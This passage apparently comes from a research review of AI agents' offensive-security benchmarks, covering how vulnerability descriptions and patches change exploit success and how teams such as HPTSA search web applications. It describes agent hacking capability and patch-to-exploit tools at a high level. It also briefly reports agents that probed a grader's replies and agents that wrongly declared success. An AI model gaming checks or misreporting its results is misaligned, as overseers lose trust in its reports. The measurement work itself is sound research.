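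A step on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a step on another. CyberGym's descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, but nearly all of them give at least the flaw's approximate location, which the Tutor LMS description doesn't. Wang, Shi and colleagues made the descriptions from the messages programmers wrote when they fixed the flaws, and dropped cases whose messages were too vague. A full bounty report has a section on how to reproduce the flaw. In BountyBench, agents with the report also get the test they have to pass and any account details they need.

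### Location and class

In AgentCyberRange, the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex program, solved 16.1% of the web tasks when given only the site's address, averaged over three attempts. It solved 33.0% when given the vulnerable pages and the classes of vulnerability. Most of the six systems improved substantially when given the pages, by up to 21.81 percentage points. Adding the classes brought smaller and less consistent gains.

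It makes sense that location matters most. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those six away, so deep pages probably got few tests or none. The small benefit from the class is more surprising, because in the invented search an agent that already knows the page goes from 33% to 100% when it learns the class. Real agents may gain less because they can often guess the class from the page. They also have to make the attack work, and GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the flaws even when it knew the page and the class. The limit of 150 steps probably contributed too, since each run covered a whole application with about seven flaws on average.

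Liu and colleagues never gave agents the class without the location, so their results don't show how much the class helps on its own. BountyBench did test this, and its eight agents together detected flaws worth $9,700 with no hint and $18,705 with the class. The totals sum all eight agents' awards, so a flaw that several agents found counts more than once. One large bounty can also change the total a lot, so the near doubling is a loose estimate.

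Zhang and colleagues point out that the official list has fewer than 1,000 classes, so anyone with enough money could run an agent once for each class instead of relying on the hint. In the invented search, six runs, one for each class, test 36 different pairs out of 360 and succeed 10% of the time. Six ordinary runs that avoid repeating each other's tests succeed just as often, so assigning a class to each run helps the random agent only by preventing repeats. It could help a real agent more if concentrating on one kind of attack makes each attempt better.

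The full report makes a much bigger difference than the class, as these results within three attempts show:

| Agent | Found and exploited a flaw with no hint | Exploited the flaw with the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
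| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0% | 37.5% |

Being good at using a report didn't make an agent good at working without one. The agent that was best without hints came fourth with the full report, and GPT-4.1 went from zero without hints to more than half with the report. Each unhinted score rests on at most five successes, so the order of the agents without hints could easily change in a rerun. Still, every agent in the table did far better with the report, and six of the eight scored at least 2.5% without hints, which means each of them found at least one flaw with only the code and a running copy.

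### Which flaw counts

Scoring rules affect the gap. CVE-Bench counts any attack that reaches one of the eight goals as a success, even if it uses a different flaw from the one in the CVE description, while CyberGym counts only attacks that trigger the target flaw.

Zhu and colleagues tested three agents on CVE-Bench with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one of them, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the vulnerability descriptions than with them. Its logs showed that without a description to narrow its search, it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll program, for example, the CVE concerns an input on an inner page, but AutoGPT broke in through the login form, which has a flaw of the same class.

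In CyberGym, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the repaired version of a program, either because they triggered a flaw other than the target or because the repair was incomplete. The benchmark doesn't count these as successes, so an agent given only the source code may find a real flaw and still fail because it isn't the target.

If the invented website had five flaws instead of one, and any of them counted, the random agent would succeed in about 8% of runs without a description, up from 1.7%. So CVE-Bench tends to understate how much harder it is to find a particular flaw without a description, and CyberGym tends to overstate how much harder it is to find any flaw without one.

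### The original scores

In 2025, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the CyberGym flaws from the source code alone and 9.4% when it also had the description. The *CyberGym* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, also gives 9.4% as the original result. The description multiplied the success rate by 2.7, far less than the factor of 13 in the 2024 experiment. Of the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, it reproduced 5 without the description and 8 with it. Adding the crash record and the patch raised the success rate well above 9.4%.

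A 24-word description apparently didn't save the agent much searching in a typical project of 387,491 lines, which may be why it didn't help more. In the logs, GPT-4.1 averaged 31.7 file-search commands per run with only the code and 30.1 with the description as well. The average fell to 22.1 with the record of where the program crashed, which lists exact functions and line numbers. The agent can also submit a file, see whether the program crashed, and try again, so it gets some information at every level. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, describes a model that kept resubmitting files and used the checker's replies to steer its search.

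With the description, the best scores in 2025 were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set and 22.0% for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. GPT-5 reached 22.0% when it could reason at length, and scored 7.7% on the same sample with minimal reasoning.

It is unclear how much the description helped GPT-4o on CVE-Bench because the paper's scores are inconsistent. The results section gives best scores over five attempts of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but the introduction gives 13% as the best score with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tracks results on the benchmark over time, lists 10% without the description and 12.5% with it. Repairs to the benchmark may explain some of these differences. According to the same list, an audit in July 2025 estimated that the best SQL injection result with descriptions dropped from about 57.5% to about 12.5% after the repairs.

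With the description, GPT-4o exploited somewhere between one and five more of the 40 flaws. It failed on at least three quarters of them even with the description, so the small gap doesn't mean it was good at finding flaws by itself.

### What has happened to the gap since

By late 2026 the scores on CVE-Bench had changed a great deal. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, in three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and their own system. In their system, a planner proposes up to three lines of attack, three agents test them at the same time, and all share notes on what has worked and failed. The first row of the table gives the 2025 result from CyberEvolver's list, within five attempts, and the other rows are for single attempts.

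| System | Without description | With description | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4o agent, 2025 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.2 in a ReAct loop | 50% | 85% | 35 |
| GLM-5.2 in OpenCode | 65% | 87.5% | 22.5 |
| GLM-5.2 in DoGNAVY-Exploit | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 (34 of the 40 flaws) | 93.1% | Not reported | At most 6.9 |

The gap between success with and without a vulnerability description is smallest for the weakest and strongest systems in the table, so its size alone doesn't show how capable a system is. The 2025 agents couldn't do much with a description, and the strongest 2026 system hardly needed one. GLM-5.2, which falls between them, could exploit most of the flaws once it knew about them but often couldn't find them by itself.

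The middle rows also show that the gap depends on more than the model. GLM-5.2 was the model in all three cases, and better scaffolding reduced the gap from 14 flaws to 1. This could be because the team's system learns more from its failures, or because it tests three ideas at once and so covers more of the search in the time available. The only relevant experiment used a different benchmark and a newer model, GLM-5.3. The full system solved 30 of 40 selected tasks, compared with 28 when the team removed the shared notes and 18 when the agents had to work one at a time. These results favour the second explanation, but only weakly, because the agents in that experiment already knew what the flaw was and only had to exploit it.

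On CVE-Bench, the gap between scores with and without a description has almost disappeared for the best systems. GPT-5.6 scores 93.1% without descriptions, so although its score with them isn't available, a description could add at most 6.9 points. The flaws date from 2024, so the newer models may also have read about them in training.

On CyberGym, by contrast, companies mostly report results with the description. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, which adds that several companies now claim more than 90%. The post criticizes most of the industry for still publishing only this level, in which the agent knows what to look for. It also argues that some of the remaining failures come from faults in the benchmark, such as descriptions that don't match the patch. Depthfirst has its own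 tests to promote, which gives it a reason to say this, but its point about reporting holds regardless. A score of 83% with the description sets no minimum for the score without it. GPT-4.1's 3.5% is from 2025, so we can't assume that the ratio of 2.7 still applies.

Secondary sources can make this worse by leaving out the setting. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of model scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6 on CyberGym and 93 on CVE-Bench, but its table omits that the agent had a description for only one of them. A reader could reasonably conclude that CyberGym is a slightly harder version of the same test.

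*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the CyberGym team, starts earlier in the process. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether agents can discover a flaw, produce a proof of concept and write a patch.

Other researchers have made the exploitation harder. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives the agent a working demonstration of a flaw and asks it to build a real attack on ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) or V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In the original tests, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that by November GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 293 of the 869 tasks, or about a third, the best result they list. ExploitGym measures only the work that remains once the agent has been shown the flaw. It can't measure a description gap because it has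 no unhinted condition.

Even there, agents don't always use what they have been given. When GLM-5.2 ran in DoGNAVY-Exploit, it captured the secret text that marks a successful attack in 110 tasks, but in 31 of them it exploited a flaw other than the one it was given. Nearly all of those 31 tasks involved ordinary programs, which offer more alternatives than the kernel or V8.

### Patches as descriptions

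A patch is often a better description of a vulnerability than the official one. It shows the lines that the programmers changed, and so the vulnerability's location, and the change itself often reveals the vulnerability's class and trigger. For example, anyone who reads the Shopizer patch can work out what the old version allowed.

In CyberGym, the median patch edits 7 lines in a single file, and the median project has 387,491 lines. If the flaw were equally likely to be anywhere, narrowing the search from the whole project to those 7 lines would take nearly 16 bits of information, almost twice as much as the invented website's entire search. This figure is rough, because some code is far more likely to contain flaws, and an experienced attacker starts there anyway.

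A patch doesn't show how an attacker's input reaches the changed lines, and finding that path can be most of the difficulty in a large program. This may be why adding the patch and the repaired code to the crash record didn't always make GPT-4.1 more efficient. With them, it used more search commands per run (27.2, up from 22.1), and more of those commands failed (10.1, up from 6.1).

Attackers may also have to recognise that a change is a security repair. Wang, Shi and colleagues used example messages to decide which repairs to keep, and several of the rejected examples contain little more than "Fix illegal memory access". Such repairs are public but come with almost no description. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined how CVE entries and patches appear in practice and found that attackers and defenders commonly have only the patch to work from. Its system generates proofs of concept from the repair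 alone, and uses feedback on failed attempts to improve the instructions it gives the model. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) studies agents on the same kind of problem in the Linux kernel, where they try to reproduce flaws that developers have already fixed.

Android phones use the Linux kernel, and a kernel fix can be public long before it reaches users, as with the Android fixes that phone makers were slow to pass on. *Aftershock* (2026) used AI agents to turn old kernel bugs into Android exploits, at a cost of hundreds of dollars each. This work used to take specialised knowledge of the kernel and a lot of manual effort.

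AI tools that turn patches into exploits also exist outside research. In November 2026, Google uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them, as Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*. Such a tool doesn't need a CVE description, so withholding details from the public record protects less than it used to. The one-day period effectively begins when the patch becomes public, even if nobody has announced what it fixes.

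An agent can fail to exploit a vulnerability even when it has the patch. Mythos Preview failed on ten of its 18 Firefox patches. Since the patches had already shown it where to look, most of those failures were probably in building the exploit rather than finding the flaw.

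## How following a recipe differs from revising a hypothesis

An agent that has the patch and still fails may understand the flaw but be unable to exploit it, or it may have a wrong hypothesis about the flaw and never revise it. Both count as the same failure in a success rate, so we have to look at what the agent does after something goes wrong to tell them apart.

### Five kinds of behaviour

Suppose an agent is testing an online shop and thinks the search box is open to SQL injection. It might behave in any of five ways:

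| Behaviour | Example | What a failure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Executing a procedure | Follows a written list of steps for SQL injection | Nothing, because the next step is already fixed |
| Repairing a step | Finds that a tool isn't installed and uses another one for the same job | How the agent carries out the step |
| Working through a menu | Tries six classes of attack in a set order | Which item comes next |
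| Revising a hypothesis | Sees that the order page reacts oddly and the search box doesn't, and moves to the order page | The agent's guess about what the flaw is or where it is |
| Devising a technique | Works out a kind of attack that no document or known class covers | The range of attacks the agent can consider |

An agent that executes a procedure or repairs its steps is following a recipe, because its plan stays the same. Working through a menu of attacks is harder to distinguish from revising a hypothesis, because in both cases the agent may fail with SQL injection and then try XSS. But the agent with a menu would have tried XSS next whatever the target had sent back, while the agent revising a hypothesis might have tried something else if the response had been different.

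Probability gives a standard for how much a guess should change. Say the agent gives a 50% chance to the search box, 30% to the order page and 20% to everything else. It runs a test that detects a flaw in the search box 80% of the time when there is one, and the test finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flaw is in the search box falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

and the chance for the order page rises to 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, so the agent should move on. If the test detects the flaw only 30% of the time, the search box falls to just 41% and the order page rises to 35%. The agent should then keep looking at the search box. Revising well therefore sometimes means sticking with a guess after a failure.

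If the question is whether an agent can deal with an unfamiliar target, "adaptive capability" should mean the ability to revise a hypothesis about that target. An agent can be very good at fixing failed steps in a recipe without ever questioning the recipe itself, and it can choose from a menu of techniques without understanding the target at all. Requiring a new technique would be too strict, because most new flaws belong to known classes.

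Researchers also use "adaptation" for other things, partly because each team needs something it can count. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two unnamed models on hacking puzzles. When the team removed the tool for running Python, the agents ran Python from the command line instead. The report calls this adaptive, but in the terms used here it is a repair. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on finding routes between linked pages, measures adaptability as how often a model still solves a task after visiting the same page twice, so a lucky escape from a loop counts as much as a reasoned one. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use "adaptation" for the work an attacker does to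 improve an agent before using it, not for anything the agent does during an attack.

### Hard cases

A scanner that tries every known attack on every input will eventually exploit any flaw on its list, but it is only working through a fixed set of options. An AI agent with a large enough budget can do the same, and it will get the same score as an agent that needed only a few well-chosen tests.

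When an agent guesses right the first time, we learn nothing about how it handles a wrong guess. It may have read the site well, been lucky, or remembered a published solution. Skilled human testers also often guess right at once, so this shouldn't count against the agent. To see how it revises a guess, we would have to give it targets where its first guess is wrong.

An agent with a correct description of a flaw may find that the site's login page is broken and have to improvise a way around it. This is a repair, because the agent's guess about the flaw never changes. A repair can still take a lot of work, as in the 2024 run that spent 70 of its 100 actions navigating a website. If the agent works out from the error messages why the login fails, it has revised a hypothesis about the login. Doing this may well draw on the same skill as revising a guess about the flaw, so it is weak evidence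 of that skill.

A hundred independent runs may produce one success. The agent that picked pairs at random on the invented website succeeded in 1.7% of its runs, so the chance of at least one success in a hundred is

1 − (1 − 6/360)^100 = 81%

Only reading the successful run would show whether that agent revised a guess.

An agent may also give up a correct hypothesis too early. With the weak test above, an agent that leaves the search box after one failure has changed its guess because of a result, but it has overreacted, and a more stubborn agent would have done better. With the strong test, leaving would have been the right decision even if the flaw was there, because we should judge the choice by what the agent knew at the time.

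If the score records only whether the flaw was exploited, the scanner, the lucky guesser, the improviser and the hundred runs all succeed. The agent that left the search box fails, even though it is the only one that definitely changed its guess about the flaw because of evidence.

### Repetition and fixation in traces

A trace is the full record of an agent's actions and their results. The simplest check is whether the agent's next action depends on the last result at all. Few studies have coded security agents' traces for this, and most of those are small or cover only failed runs.

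Seah and colleagues ran one of the larger exercises, with ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles in the easier test set alone. They counted an attempt as repetitive if the agent made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, which happened in 12.4% of one model's attempts and 28.9% of the other's. Consecutive pieces of reasoning shared more than three quarters of their words in 3.6% and 55.3% of attempts, respectively.

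Both measures are crude. The example of repetition is an agent typing "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be a sensible way to walk north in a text game. The example of stagnant reasoning is an agent trying to give up on a system that had stopped responding. The scaffold may also cause loops. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of hacking agents, attributes 68% of their looping to prompts with no explicit stopping condition and 22% to agents that didn't share what they had done. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of long programming tasks, recorded 877 identical calls in a row in one run.

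An agent can also keep varying its commands while holding on to the same refuted idea, and counting identical calls would miss this. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) uses a better rule, under which changing only a username, a file path, a word list or a command option doesn't count as a different approach. The paper compares two versions of PentestGPT, a system for penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses), on three practice machines. The older version ran the open model Kimi K2.5, with a person typing in its commands. The newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8 and worked without a person entering commands.

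The team reviewed three runs in which the older system got stuck, and in each it had fixated on one approach. On a machine called Bob, it spent about six rounds trying variations of one way to gain administrator rights. In one run on the same machine, the newer system also tried a route through the web server program, found that it didn't work, and got in with a password it had recovered. We would want to see this from an agent that revises its guesses. But solutions for these machines are public, so Claude may have remembered part of the answer. The two systems also differ in nearly every respect, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

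Lovelace and colleagues then ran the newer system with Claude Opus 5 three times on a harder machine, and it failed in the opposite way. Each run used 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of them to list and test parts of the target, and two runs never attempted an exploit. The system never repeated a task with the same objective, so a test for repetition would have missed this failure.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest hand-coded study of failed security runs. It covers 200 failed attempts, 40 from each of five systems. Two researchers coded the attempts separately and then settled their disagreements.

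| Main failure | Share of 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command | 26% |
| Misread output or gap in knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Committed too early to one path | 16% |
| Explored too long without attacking | 12% |
| Failed to link several steps | 12% |

In the top two rows, 42% of the failures, the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out. Adding documentation for the tools raised one system's score on 104 web tasks from 27% to 38%, which supports this reading. The other kinds of failure, 58% of the total, persisted even with better tools. They made up 79% of the failures on a network of five machines, where an attack takes many steps.

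Deng and colleagues found early commitment in 16% of the failures they coded, about 32 attempts. They define it as going deep into one path before looking around enough. An agent can do this before any evidence refutes the path, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents ignored evidence. Committing early to the right path looks efficient, and because the study coded only failures, we don't know how often successful runs did it.

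Less detailed accounts describe similar behaviour. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) found that agents in hacking competitions made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, and that some then repeated failing commands or started over. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues saw agents give up early or wrongly declare success.

Agents that look for the causes of ordinary software faults also have to form and drop guesses. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) categorized how models reasoned when diagnosing faults in cloud systems and found that the evidence for their hypotheses was often weak. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a comparison of 9,374 programming runs in which gathering context and checking the work separated successes from failures. It also describes research on "lucky passes", where an agent fixes the problem through brittle trial and error.

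### Whether switching helps

An agent that often changes its approach isn't necessarily revising a hypothesis. *Gym-Anything* (2026) examined 2,981 runs in which agents operated ordinary software. The agent switched from the graphical interface to the command line or another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Struggling agents have more reason to switch, so this doesn't show that switching is harmful, but it does show that counting switches doesn't measure adaptation. In games the pattern can reverse. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) found in 2,246 episodes that winning agents went back and forth more than losing ones, and interpreted this as agents revising failed plans.

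A fairer test compares the agent with one that switches equally often but at random. If the agent's switches are no better, the results it saw weren't guiding them. Seah and colleagues came close to this test by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model made about 142% more distinct tool calls, and its average score fell by about 39%. This drop doesn't show whether the model's switches at the lower temperature were well chosen, because high temperature also makes a model's commands less reliable.

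Deng and colleagues built a system that estimates how hard each path is and can drop one after three attempts. It solved up to 91% of the web tasks, while the best other system solved 61%. Better tools alone raised its score from 54% to 68%, so switching paths more effectively can explain only part of the gain. Running the system with paths dropped at random would show how large that part is.

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded runs of programming agents to test whether a program could spot a failing run early and restart it. Under a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting the runs that looked bad beat restarting the same share at random by at most 1.98 percentage points. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks. Among attempts at the same task, predictions based on the first 20,000 tokens were no better than chance.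 This is a reason not to judge an agent from the start of a trace. However, the predictors used features such as action counts and a small language model, and a person reading the trace for hypotheses the agent abandoned might do better.

### One long run or several short ones

An agent that learns from its failures should gain more from a longer run than from a fresh start. Suppose instead that it learns nothing, and succeeds at each step with a fixed chance h. A run of b steps succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − h)^b. If we split those steps into K separate runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is

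1 − [(1 − h)^(b/K)]^K = 1 − (1 − h)^b

The two are equal, so at equal cost any difference between one long run and several short ones shows what the agent's history is worth to it. On the invented website, with 12 tests in total, the results are:

| Agent | One run of 12 tests | Two runs of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Picks pairs at random | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Follows the same fixed list each time | 3.3% | 1.7% |
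| Asks ideal questions, chosen afresh in each run | 100% | 32% |

One long run can beat several short ones even if the agent never revises a hypothesis. A scanner with a fixed list of tests does better in one long run only because a restarted scanner repeats its first six tests. A restarted agent also has to log in and learn the site again. An agent that revises its hypotheses is expected to do better in one long run, but that result doesn't prove that it revises. Better results from the short runs are more informative, since they suggest that the agent's own history hurt its performance.

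There is some evidence that security agents gain more from starting over than from running longer. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, one model used up its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped. On the easier set, the same model had both successes and failures in its ten attempts at 49% of the puzzles, and the other model did at 57%. Newer agents may make better use of a long run, since *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the same harder set kept rising as agents spent more.

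Wei and colleagues found that an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, did better with 30 rounds per run than with 10, and better with 10 attempts than with 1, with diminishing returns for both. In the longer runs, the agent often got stuck repeating one command. The team then had the model read each failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before the next one. On 36 puzzles, this worked better than restarting with the same instructions, so the model could use information from its failures once it had started again.

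Larger experiments come from outside security. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave agents open-ended programming and optimisation problems with up to 100 million tokens per session, and compared their progress with that of independent attempts. The best of n attempts beats the best of m other attempts with probability n/(n + m), because each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, these odds are worth

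400 × log₁₀(n/m)

points, so ten times as many attempts gain 400 points. The agents often beat this rate early in a session and fell below it later. On one shape-packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long one by 264 points, which means winning about 82% of comparisons. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points. The best human contestants on similar problems kept improving faster than this rate for days, so the slowdown isn't a property of the problems.

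Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to an approach that becomes harder to leave as the session grows. They didn't test this directly, but *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a session that fits. After GPT-6.1 Sol had spent 8.2 hours rebuilding an existing program, 52 of its 55 checks in the next hour were on how the program coloured code, although only one of its 173 failing tests involved that. It gained nothing in that hour, while two fresh sessions starting from the same code checked many features and passed new tests within half an hour. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar effect in teams of agents. Their edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30, then grew again when the team kept its best solution and discarded the conversation.

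Srinivasan and colleagues found the opposite for programming agents, where continuing a run beat restarting it from nothing in 216 of 224 settings. At limits of 75,000 and 100,000 tokens, continuing won in 111 of 112 settings, while the shape-packing agent's history kept helping until about 38 million tokens. The two teams count tokens differently, but the gap is so large that most of the restarted runs had probably just lost useful work. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write programs for robots, supports this. One long session beat three short ones by only 2.9 points for the model that could reach a first success within a short session, but by 14.5 to 31.9 points for the four that couldn't.

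Restarting can also beat one long run for a reason unrelated to the agent's ideas. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), two runs of 30 calls scored 9% on four hard tasks, while one run of 60 calls scored 5%. All of the advantage came from reusing the calls left over when a long run broke down, usually after three badly formatted tool calls in a row. To measure revision with this comparison, researchers have to separate such breakdowns from runs in which the agent was still working on a bad guess.

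Some targets don't allow a restart. A site may lock an account after several failed logins or block an address after a suspicious request, so the next attempt starts from a worse position. An attacker can't make up for poor revision by starting over repeatedly on such a target.

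## Teams of agents on vulnerabilities they were not told about

A long run keeps an agent's early mistakes in its context along with everything it has learned, and a fresh run discards both. One way to avoid this tradeoff is to use a team of agents, in which each member starts with a nearly empty context and a manager keeps a record of what the others found. Zhu and colleagues built a team like this, called HPTSA ("hierarchical planning and task-specific agents"), to fix a weakness exposed by the 2024 experiment, in which the single agent picked one class of vulnerability and didn't try another. The first version of the paper, by Fang and colleagues in the same group, appeared in June 2024, and EACL, a computational linguistics conference, published the final version in March 2026.

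### Planner, manager and specialists

HPTSA has three levels. A planner explores the website, decides which classes of vulnerability to try and on which pages, and writes instructions. A manager chooses specialists to carry them out and reads the results. It can then send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions, or send a different one.

The six specialists do the hacking. Four each handle one class of vulnerability: XSS, SQL injection, CSRF, and server-side template injection, in which an attacker inserts code into the templates a server uses to build its pages. The fifth runs the ZAP scanner, and the sixth is a general web hacker. All six have a browser, a terminal and file tools, and the SQL injection specialist also has sqlmap, a program that finds and exploits SQL injection automatically.

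Zhu and colleagues also gathered 15 books, papers and tutorials for the specialists to read, such as *Web Hacking 101*. These cover whole classes of attack, and those with dates are from 2006 to 2023, before any of the test flaws became public, so they are unlikely to contain the answers. The team also adjusted the prompts for each vulnerability to supply details such as a user account.

Splitting the work saves a lot of reading. At 1,000 tokens per step, one agent reads 300,000 tokens over 24 steps, but three agents that take 8 steps each read

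3 × 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 108,000

tokens. The real saving is smaller, since each new specialist has to log in and find its way around again. An average HPTSA run cost $4.39, compared with $3.52 for the single agent with descriptions in the original experiment.

### Results on 14 web flaws

The test set has 14 web vulnerabilities of at least medium severity, all published between February and May 2024, after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. Going by the paper's short descriptions, nine of them belong to classes covered by a specialist agent: four XSS flaws, three SQL injections and two CSRF flaws. The other five, including one that let anyone download a shop's invoices, do not.

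HPTSA exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, and 18% of its single attempts succeeded. These are 2.0 and 4.3 times the results of the single agent without descriptions. The percentages and ratios in the paper fit the following counts, which are reconstructions:

| System (GPT-4 unless stated) | Successful runs, of 70 | Flaws exploited, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| HPTSA | 13 | 6 |
| HPTSA with OpenAI's o3 | 11 | 5 |
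| HPTSA without documents | 6 | about 5 |
| HPTSA with general agents instead of specialists | 6 | 3 |
| Specialists called at random, no hierarchy | 1 | 1 |
| Single agent without descriptions | 3 | 3 |

Over five attempts, the single agent with descriptions did 1.8 times as well as HPTSA, which is consistent with it exploiting 11 of the 14 flaws. That agent was also given the vulnerable endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. CVE descriptions often leave these out, so the comparison probably overstates how much a description alone would help.

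ZAP, Metasploit and the general-purpose multi-agent system MetaGPT exploited none of the vulnerabilities. MetaGPT did worse than the single agent, so using more agents is not enough on its own to improve results.

If HPTSA had an 18% chance on every flaw, five independent attempts would exploit

1 − (1 − 0.18)^5 = 63%

of them, not 42%. The 13 successes instead fell on 6 flaws, which HPTSA exploited in a bit under half of its attempts, and it never exploited the other 8. With only 14 flaws, a shortfall this large would happen about one time in ten even if all the flaws were equally hard, so this is modest evidence. It does suggest that HPTSA improved reliability more than reach. The single agent's three successes were on three different flaws, as one would expect from occasional luck.

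The June 2024 preprint reported higher scores, 53% within five attempts and 33% on single attempts. Fang and colleagues reported 15 flaws in the preprint, but their tables listed 14. The published version replaced two of those flaws with others. It also gave the SQL injection specialist sqlmap, which a ten-minute limit in OpenAI's system had previously ruled out.

In both versions, the single agent's results are consistent with exploiting 3 flaws without descriptions and 11 with them, but the number that fits the team's results fell from 8 to 6. The change of test set could explain the whole drop if the team had exploited the discarded flaws on nearly every attempt. Whatever the cause, a couple of flaws can move the headline figure by ten points.

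### What the parts contribute

To find out which parts of HPTSA mattered, Zhu and colleagues removed them one at a time. Replacing the specialists with general agents halved the number of flaws exploited. Removing the documents more than halved the success rate of single attempts, but lowered the five-attempt score by only 20%. (No whole number of flaws gives exactly 20%. Five instead of six is the closest.)

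Removing the hierarchy and calling specialists at random caused the biggest loss, lowering pass at 5 by a factor of 6 and pass at 1 by a factor of 13. This looks like a fair test of chosen switches between specialists against random ones, and the chosen switches had 13 successes to 1.

However, the random version may also have had fewer tries. In the one HPTSA run that the paper describes in detail, the manager launched specialists nine times. Suppose that each launch has a 2.3% chance of success, whoever chooses it. Nine launches then succeed with probability

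1 − (1 − 0.023)^9 = 19%

which is HPTSA's rate. A single random launch would succeed in about 1.6 of 70 runs, and the random version succeeded in 1. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many specialists the random version could launch. If it launched one per attempt, the extra tries could account for the whole difference, and the manager's choices might have added nothing.

The version with general agents kept the planner and manager but exploited only 3 flaws, the same number as the lone agent. So without the specialists that people had prepared, the hierarchy did little to widen the range of flaws exploited.

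### A run against flusity-CMS

The clearest view of the manager at work is a run against flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites that contains two of the 14 flaws, one XSS and one CSRF. HPTSA exploited both in a single run, including the CSRF flaw that the 2024 agent had missed without a description:

| Launch | Specialist | Instructions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | XSS | Look for XSS | Logged in, stopped before the admin area and listed ideas |
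| 2 | XSS | Look for XSS | Exploited an XSS flaw in the form for writing posts, but not the target |
| 3 | XSS | Look for XSS | Explored the admin menus and exploited the target flaw in a gallery add-on |
| 4 | SQL injection | Explore the site | Failed on the login page |
| 5 | SQL injection | Explore the site | Failed on the login page, then on the form for writing posts |
| 6 | SQL injection | Explore the site | Failed on the login page, then on two search features |
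| 7 | CSRF | Target menus and actions in the admin area | Exploited the target flaw in the page for creating menus |
| 8 | CSRF | Target menus and actions in the admin area | Failed on the form for writing posts |
| 9 | CSRF | Target menus and actions in the admin area | Failed on the form for writing posts |

Zhu and colleagues give two examples of the system using earlier results, which they compare to how an expert tester might work. The XSS specialist concentrated on a particular page in its second launch, and the manager sent the CSRF specialist to the admin area after the SQL injection attempts. The narrower instructions for launch 7 are better evidence of adaptation, because the manager wrote them after six reports on the site, and the next specialist succeeded at once.

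In other parts of the run, the manager seems to have followed a fixed list. It launched each specialist three times, whatever happened. It launched the CSRF specialist twice more after it had succeeded, and the SQL injection specialist attacked the login page three times in a row. By then the XSS specialist had found two flaws in the admin area, but the SQL injection specialist still got only general instructions. This is a single run, which the researchers chose as a success story, so the manager may have been more or less responsive in others.

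### Pages that no link led to

The set includes a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in changedetection.io, a program that monitors web pages for changes. Several specialist agents never reached the vulnerable page, so launching specialists repeatedly helped because a later one might reach it.

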